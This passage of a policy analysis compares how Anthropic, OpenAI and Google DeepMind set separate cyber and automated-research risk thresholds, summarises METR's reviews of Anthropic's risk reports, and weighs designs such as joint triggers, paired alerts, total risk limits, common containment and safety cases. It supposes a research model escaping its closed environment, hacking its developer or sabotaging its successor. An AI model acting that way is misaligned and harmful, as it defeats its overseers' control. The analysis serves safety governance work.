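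This reply does not help with a model just under both thresholds, because neither set applies to it. One could answer that companies should simply set their thresholds low enough to leave room for the other risks. With a limit of 1 and no interaction, each threshold would have to come down to 0.5. With the interaction from the earlier example, it would have to come down to about 0.42, since

0.42 + 0.42 + 0.17 ≈ 1.

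Lower thresholds would solve the adding-up problem and give earlier warning. But they would also require full cyber safeguards for a model at 0.45 for hacking with no research ability, even though it would carry less than half of the acceptable risk.

Companies may already have left some margin for the joint risk. OpenAI's precautionary rating had the same effect as a lower threshold for that model, and Google sets its critical levels at the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm. But no company has published how much risk it associates with each threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether two risks just below their thresholds would add up to an acceptable total.

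Any such room could also shrink. When Google decides whether it has reduced a misuse risk enough, it may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. If so, Google reasons that its own model adds little danger. This may be true for one release, but several companies reasoning the same way could together create a large risk that none of them counts. At Anthropic, if this kind of argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve the risk report.

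### Overall judgements and METR's reviews

People who assess a model as a whole could notice a combination of capabilities that every separate threshold misses. Anthropic's risk reports must include such an overall assessment, but the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not prescribe how to derive it from the separate estimates for each threat.

In August, Anthropic rated four threats and raised two of the ratings, though neither above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The risk from misalignment rose from "very low". The risk from known chemical and biological weapons also rose, after Anthropic disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that block dangerous requests. The risk from automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because the best tests had become too easy for the models.

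Four risks that are each rated low may not be low in total. If "low" can mean anything up to 0.3 in the unit used above, the total could be as high as 1.2. The gap in the classifiers also shows that experienced people can rely on a safeguard for almost a year without realising that part of it is missing.

METR has checked these judgements by reviewing parts of both of Anthropic's risk reports. METR (2026) did not think the February report supported its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of questions, and noted its earlier finding that people give poorly calibrated answers to similar surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

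Based on the report alone, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. So Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but its report did not show why. A similar report would be a poor basis for judging the next model, which will not yet have had months of public use.

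METR found that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, and that this too could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic had asked mainly whether a model could fully automate the research. The criticism bears directly on separate thresholds, because a model that could do half of the research and was also an excellent hacker could be more dangerous than Anthropic's assessment suggested. METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and other evidence that would reveal progress earlier.

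METR reviewed the August report in the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and its feedback did not change any of their conclusions. According to thezvi, METR questions the report's methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

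METR had much better access for its November review of the section on automated research, and this evidently helped it find a problem that was hard to see from the public report. The review found that the risk was low but that the threshold had plausibly been crossed, which shows that an outsider can disagree with a company about whether a model has reached a threshold and still agree about the risk.

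Each of METR's three reviews covers a single section of a risk report. A reviewer of the misalignment section can consider hacking, and a reviewer of the research section can consider acceleration, but the combined risk also needs a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but did not, and he thinks it should at least request one next time.

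Overall judgements also go out of date. The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. The Indian Express reports that by the end of October the company had finished training two more internal models, known to METR as Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic must publish extra analysis for a riskier internal model, which limits the delay somewhat. But the 30-day deadline starts only when the company decides that the model is riskier.

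### A number nobody can measure

Nobody can yet measure the interaction, so one could object that a rule based on it would be arbitrary and that companies should keep to capabilities they can test.

A company does not need an exact figure to make a decision, however. In the invented example with a correlation of 0.7, expected harm is

0.4 + 0.152 × extra cost of having both.

If the limit is 1, the company exceeds it once the extra harm is more than about 4, compared with 15 if the crossings are independent. The company's experts would therefore only need to judge whether a model with both abilities would do extra harm equal to at least four single crossings. They might still disagree, but that is much easier to judge than the exact size of the interaction. The adding-up error exists even if the interaction is zero.

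Nuclear engineers also started with little data on common-cause failures. Without better data, they often assume that about a tenth of failures are shared, and they replace that assumption as records accumulate. But they can draw on thousands of reactor-years of operation and on many pumps of the same design. AI companies have a handful of incidents, most from a few months of 2026, and the models change before anyone has learned much about them.

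The lack of data is therefore a good reason not to base the decision on a formula. A company under pressure to release a model could assume an interaction small enough to justify the release, and outsiders would have no evidence to prove it wrong. The lack of data is a weaker reason to ignore the combination altogether, because leaving the interaction out of the sum amounts to assuming it is zero, and that assumption has no better evidence behind it.

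### Gaps in the three frameworks

The table shows whether the companies' written policies and published procedures cover the four errors for models that combine hacking and AI research. "Partly covered" means that a rule or procedure could catch the error but might not.

| Error | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up | Partly covered: every risk report must include an overall assessment, but there is no stated limit and cyber is not a required threat | Partly covered: reviewers now ask whether a model's combined protections are sufficient, but there is no stated limit | Open: a model that reaches no level counts as an acceptable risk |
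| Interaction | Partly covered: recommendations for automated research address catastrophic harm by any route, but Anthropic does not commit to them | Partly covered: High in cyber requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, but High in both adds nothing | Partly covered: Google treats research as a risk factor for other dangers, but sets safeguards "relative just to the specific" level |
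| Correlation | Partly covered: Anthropic expects automated research to bring other threats quickly, but has no rule for hacking skill that comes first | Open: OpenAI measures every tracked category, but crossing one threshold does not require preparation for another | Partly covered: assessments include shared skills such as agency and tool use, but these have no levels of their own |
| Lead time | Partly covered: an expected doubling of progress meets the research threshold, but sets no deadline for cyber safeguards | Covered on paper: development must halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Partly covered: Google may test more often or move its alerts when progress speeds up |

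OpenAI's halt at Critical is the only rule that fully deals with one of the errors. If a company stops when its safeguards are not ready, it no longer matters how quickly the model reached Critical. But OpenAI only has to specify the safeguards before it resumes, and it had published no standard for them when Astra was rated Critical. The rule also does not help a company whose model reaches High sooner than it expected.

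Google's framework is the clearest case of separate triggers underestimating the joint risk, because it would allow Google to treat a model just below its AI research and cyber levels like one with neither ability. Google's reviewers can do more than the framework requires, since Google notes that other security and risk considerations may lead to stricter safeguards. The company has also published broad assessments of Argon and restricted access to it, so such a model would probably get a good deal of attention in practice.

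Any formal cyber tier at Anthropic would be in its separate compliance framework. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says this framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi. If Calvin is right, the document that covers cyber has no binding provisions for internal deployment, where hacking and automated research are most likely to interact.

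None of the three companies requires itself to bring forward work on cyber safeguards when AI research speeds up. Google comes closest because it can move its alerts, but it has made this optional.

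## Ways to couple the thresholds, and the case for keeping them apart

A company could couple its cyber and AI research thresholds without merging them. The easiest way is to retest a model for one ability whenever it triggers an alert for the other. The two thresholds could also share safeguards, and the most useful ones to share are those that contain a model inside the company. Neither measure does much to reduce the risk from a model just below both thresholds, which would require lower thresholds or a limit on total risk.

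Parts of the five designs below already exist. The European Union's code of practice includes a judgement of overall risk and common security measures, and Google uses safety cases. The joint trigger, the paired alerts and the rule that a safety case must cover combinations were invented for this comparison.

### A joint trigger at lower levels

The company can use the tests it already runs to find models that pass a lower threshold for each ability, and the staff who now judge whether a model has crossed a threshold could judge this too. Deciding how low to set these thresholds is harder.

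In the invented unit used earlier, a model at either ordinary threshold carries a risk of 1, and the company accepts a total of 1. If we ignore any interaction and assume that models below both thresholds are spread evenly across all possible pairs of scores, half of these models carry a total risk above 1. With both lower thresholds at *t*, where *t* is at most 0.5, the trigger covers (1 − *t*)² of these models. False alarms, which are covered models with a total risk below 1, make up (1 − 2*t*)² ÷ 2 of all models below both ordinary thresholds.

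| Lower threshold for each ability | Share of the too-risky models caught | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 68% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 82% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 28% |

The trigger misses models that are much better at one ability than the other. A model that scores 0.9 for hacking and 0.3 for research has a total risk of 1.2, but the trigger misses it because its research score is below the lower threshold of 0.4. The trigger would probably miss fewer models in practice, because models that are good at one ability tend to be good at the other.

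Measurement makes them worse again. If each test detects 80 per cent of the models over its lower threshold, and the tests err independently, both will detect such a model only

0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent

of the time. The company could treat "cannot rule it out" as a pass, as OpenAI has done with its precautionary ratings, but that means more false alarms. These are expensive, because the full cyber set restricts customers, many of whom defend networks for a living.

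A joint trigger would correct much of the adding-up error and give the company an earlier start on both sets of safeguards.

### Paired alerts

One way to couple the thresholds is to require that when either AI research or cyber capability triggers an alert, the company reassesses the other capability and revisits the schedule for its safeguards. Testing staff can follow this rule without asking permission, and senior staff need to step in only if the new result changes something.

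In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.7, a model that has crossed one threshold has a 76 per cent chance of having crossed the other. About one forced assessment in four would therefore find that the model had not crossed the second threshold. A false alarm wastes only testing time, but that can be considerable. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's voluntary code, suggests at least 20 business days for testing most risks.

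A four-week assessment takes about a fifth of the 4.7 months that the AI Security Institute gives as the doubling time for AI models' cyber skill. If automated research made progress five times as fast, cyber skill would double in roughly the time the assessment took. A company at that stage would have to rely on quick automated tests or pause development while it finished the slower ones.

The change of schedule may be more useful than the test. OpenAI already tests its models for every danger it tracks, so it might learn little from a forced cyber assessment. Signatories of the EU code must also estimate when they will first have a model above the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and state their assumptions. A research alert would be a good reason to redo the cyber estimate, because faster research makes its assumptions about pace less reliable.

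Paired alerts address the correlation and lead-time errors but not the adding-up error, since a model at 0.8 for both abilities would get two up-to-date results below the thresholds. To use paired alerts, Anthropic would first need a cyber level to attach an alert to, perhaps one from its separate compliance framework.

### One limit on total risk

A company can couple the thresholds by estimating the probability and severity of each danger, adding an allowance for their interaction, and comparing the total with a single limit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend deriving capability thresholds from a limit on risk, which is a more practical version of the same idea.

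The EU code comes close to this. Before they go ahead with a model, signatories must determine that each identified risk "and the overall systemic risk" are acceptable, with a safety margin. But they choose their own criteria and may express their estimates in words, so a company that rates two risks "moderate" has no obvious way to add them.

A total limit would in principle correct the adding-up, interaction and correlation errors together, but the estimates may be too poor to support it. If the true risk could be three times the estimate, a company that wants to stay below 1 must hold back every model with an estimated total above about 0.33, including a fairly harmless model at 0.2 for each ability.

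Someone above the cyber and research teams also has to make the decision, since neither team sees the total. The code describes a suitable arrangement, in which a board committee oversees risk and the executive who monitors it does not also run research or products. Such an arrangement matters more for a total limit than for a fixed threshold, because a small change in an estimate can decide whether a product is released.

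### Common containment and security

Under this design, reaching either threshold triggers the same standard for closed environments, monitoring, staff access and weight security. The company writes the standard in advance, and its security staff or an outside auditor can check whether a model's setup meets it. This reduces the combined risk that worries people most, a research model hacking its developer, without anyone having to estimate how research and cyber capabilities interact.

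The EU code applies a basic standard of this kind to nearly every model it covers, whatever the danger. Samwald and colleagues list measures such as a register of every copy of the weights, encryption, isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out, and checks for tampering with training data. They count AI models among the possible insider threats. They also expect protection against a non-state group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, roughly the class of attacker that RAND's SL3 should stop.

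A company need not apply these measures to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This exemption makes more sense for preventing theft than for containment. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but the model can still attack its developer's network from the inside.

The expert survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) gives some support to the view that many safeguards work across different kinds of danger. Eight measures stood out across four areas of risk. Between 62 and 87 per cent of respondents, depending on the area, agreed that outside audits before deployment would reduce risk. The survey collected opinions rather than testing the measures, and it predates the incidents of 2026.

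The main drawback of a common standard is that it applies strict containment to models that need only part of it. Constant monitoring uses extra computing power, and closed environments slow down researchers who need outside data. A common standard also doesn't fix the adding-up error as long as a model has to reach one of the thresholds before the standard applies.

### A safety case that covers combinations

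The safety case for a research model might depend on the claim that the model cannot escape its closed environment. A good score on a hacking test could disprove that claim. The company would therefore list the claims behind each safety case and reopen the case whenever a test of another ability undermines one of them. This couples the two abilities without quantifying how they interact.

Signatories of the EU code already have to do something similar. Before placing a model on the market, they must give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and includes foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, they must update the report. OpenAI documents such conditions under its Frontier Governance Framework. The additional rule would require the justification to cover abilities in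 combination.

It could not cover every combination. The code lists 14 capabilities as possible sources of risk, which makes

14 × 13 ÷ 2 = 91 pairs,

before anyone considers three at a time. A company would do better to start from a few scenarios, such as theft, escape or sabotage of a successor, and ask which abilities each one requires.

Staff who know the model would write the case, and a reviewer would decide whether to accept it. This could correct the interaction error and reveal safeguards that would fail together. The process might take weeks, but false reassurance is a greater danger. A less thorough reviewer than METR might have accepted Anthropic's February risk report as it stood.

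### Three test models

Suppose that a company has three models:

- A *cyber specialist* is at 1.3 for hacking and 0.2 for research.
- A *research model* is at 1.2 for research and 1.1 for hacking. It refuses customers' requests for cyber help, but employees use a version without those refusals.
- A *general model* is at 0.8 for both.

The table is based on three assumptions: ordinary thresholds remain in place, a joint trigger has lower thresholds of 0.5, and alerts are set a little below 0.8.

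| Design | Cyber specialist | Research model | General model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint trigger | Adds nothing to the cyber set | Adds nothing if the company tests the employees' version | Requires both sets |
| Paired alerts | Force a research test, which finds little | Force a new cyber test, which should include the employees' version | Force both tests, but no safeguards |
| Total limit | Over the limit at 1.5 | Far over the limit when employees use it | Over the limit at 1.6, before any interaction |
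| Common standards | Add containment and monitoring | Contain the version that employees use | Require nothing |
| Safety case | Needs a short argument that research skill is too weak to matter | Must explain why containment would hold against the model's own hacking | Useful only if models below the thresholds need a case |

Coupling should add little for the cyber specialist, and under most of the designs it does add little. The exception is when a company lets the specialist work alongside another model that is good at research, because the two together might do what neither could do alone. Rules that rate one model at a time would miss this, whereas a safety case could cover it. The EU code lists interactions with other AI models as a possible source of risk.

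The research model's rating depends on which version the company tests. The customers' version might score close to zero for hacking because it refuses every task. Under the EU code, testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards where that is appropriate, and an assessment normally covers all the versions that contribute to the risk, so it is hard to justify rating only the version with refusals. But even an accurate rating helps little if the cyber safeguards consist of refusals and identity checks for customers. The common standard is the best design for this model because it also applies when the model is used inside the company.

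Only the joint trigger and the total limit require safeguards for the general model. The company could make the joint trigger much less burdensome by having it require the common standard instead of both full sets of safeguards. A model over both lower thresholds would then get containment and monitoring, and customers would face no new restrictions until the model reached an ordinary threshold. False alarms would use computing power and researchers' time but would not slow outside defenders. OpenAI has done something comparable by monitoring all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

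Paired alerts and common containment look like the best first steps, since they need no new risk estimates. A joint trigger for containment would fill most of the remaining gap, but it would require deciding where to put the lower thresholds.

### The case for separate thresholds

Supporters can point out that separate thresholds are easier to state, test and audit. An auditor can ask whether a model completed a certain kind of attack, but cannot easily check whether a company weighted a combination of capabilities correctly. This is a strong objection to a total limit and a fair one to a safety case. It hardly applies to paired alerts, where an auditor only has to compare the dates of the alert and the new test. Separate thresholds are also vaguer than they look. The Frontier Model Forum notes that several cyber thresholds depend on words such as "significant" or "material", which leave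 each developer to decide how much help to attackers is too much.

Different threats also need different safeguards. Identity checks can keep criminals away from a hacking model, but they don't stop a research model from sabotaging its successor. Applying every safeguard to every model would waste money and could delay safety work, as OpenAI's cyber restrictions did during the Hugging Face investigation. Frameworks should share only the safeguards that work against both dangers and leave customer restrictions with the cyber threshold. A joint trigger that applies both full sets of safeguards would still have this problem, which is another reason to limit it to containment.

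A combined score can hide a severe single danger. A model at 1.6 for hacking and zero for research has an average of 0.8, which looks acceptable. Adding the scores avoids that mistake, but a company might still subtract the benefits to defenders. If it valued those at 0.7, the total would fall to

1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9.

The company can prevent this by keeping a limit for each risk as well as one for the total. The EU code requires signatories to assess both the individual risks and the overall risk, so an unacceptable cyber risk remains unacceptable even if the overall risk is low.

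The fourth objection is that a conditional clause can become a loophole, as in the dispute over misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Every added condition gives a company another way to argue that a rule does not apply. A joint trigger has this weakness too, because a company can avoid it by showing that either score is below its lower threshold.

Careful drafting can remove most of the problem. The policy can state that a second ability can only add to the safeguards the company already owes. For the joint trigger, it can put the burden on the company to show that a model is below a lower threshold. Test results could still be disputed, but that is also true with separate thresholds.

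Together, these objections are good reasons not to replace the two thresholds with one score. They are much weaker against rules that keep both thresholds unchanged and add a test or a layer of containment.

### What laws and outside bodies require

Under the EU code, signatories develop scenarios for each risk and model it separately. The code does not explicitly require them to model combined capabilities. They must always consider four risks, including cyber offence and loss of control, which are the same four that OpenAI uses in its Frontier Governance Framework. Automated AI research is not a separate category, although loss of control includes models that create or improve other models by themselves.

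Other parts of the code do point towards combinations. When signatories identify risks, they must consider the nature of each one, including whether it can trigger other risks or a chain reaction. They must also consider the sources of risk, and the code lists offensive cyber capabilities and the ability to automate AI research separately among these. Samwald and colleagues define a source as a factor that could create a risk "alone or in combination with other factors". Signatories must then take the nature and sources of the risks into account in their modelling.

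A company that ignored a research model's hacking skill when it modelled loss of control would therefore have trouble defending the result. But a company could comply with the code without writing a scenario that starts from both abilities, and the code does not specify how to combine the separate risks into an overall one. OpenAI does not explain in its public summary how it judges the overall risk.

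The code has a narrow reach. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter concerns only providers of the most advanced models. The drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

California's Senate Bill 53 leaves companies more freedom, since none of the duties described here requires them to couple one threshold with another. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties: publishing a framework, publishing a report before releasing a new frontier model, sending catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reporting critical safety incidents. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine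 (2025), adds that developers must be more open about how they define and assess their catastrophic risk thresholds.

That was deliberate. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, in its analysis of the bill, called it "a very light-touch approach" based on transparency and much narrower than the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. New York's RAISE Act also relies largely on developers' own safety protocols and incident reports.

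The risk assessments that California collects could still be useful because, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters, they cover risk from a developer's internal use of its models. Hacking and automated research are most likely to combine in that internal use. But California can also penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that writes a precise coupling rule takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids.

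The Frontier Model Forum has no power over its members, but its February 2026 report on cyber risk usefully advises companies to state the assumptions in their threat models, including the skills and resources an attacker needs, and to update them as new information arrives. A company that followed this advice could reopen its cyber assessment when automated research made powerful hacking tools cheaper to develop.

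The forum also suggests starting with a training compute threshold, then comparing each new model with a reference model to see whether its general capability has changed in a way that matters for cyber. This comparison could identify a model just below both thresholds for closer study. It would work less well for a model specialized in cyber, whose hacking skill can improve without much change in general capability or a large new training run.
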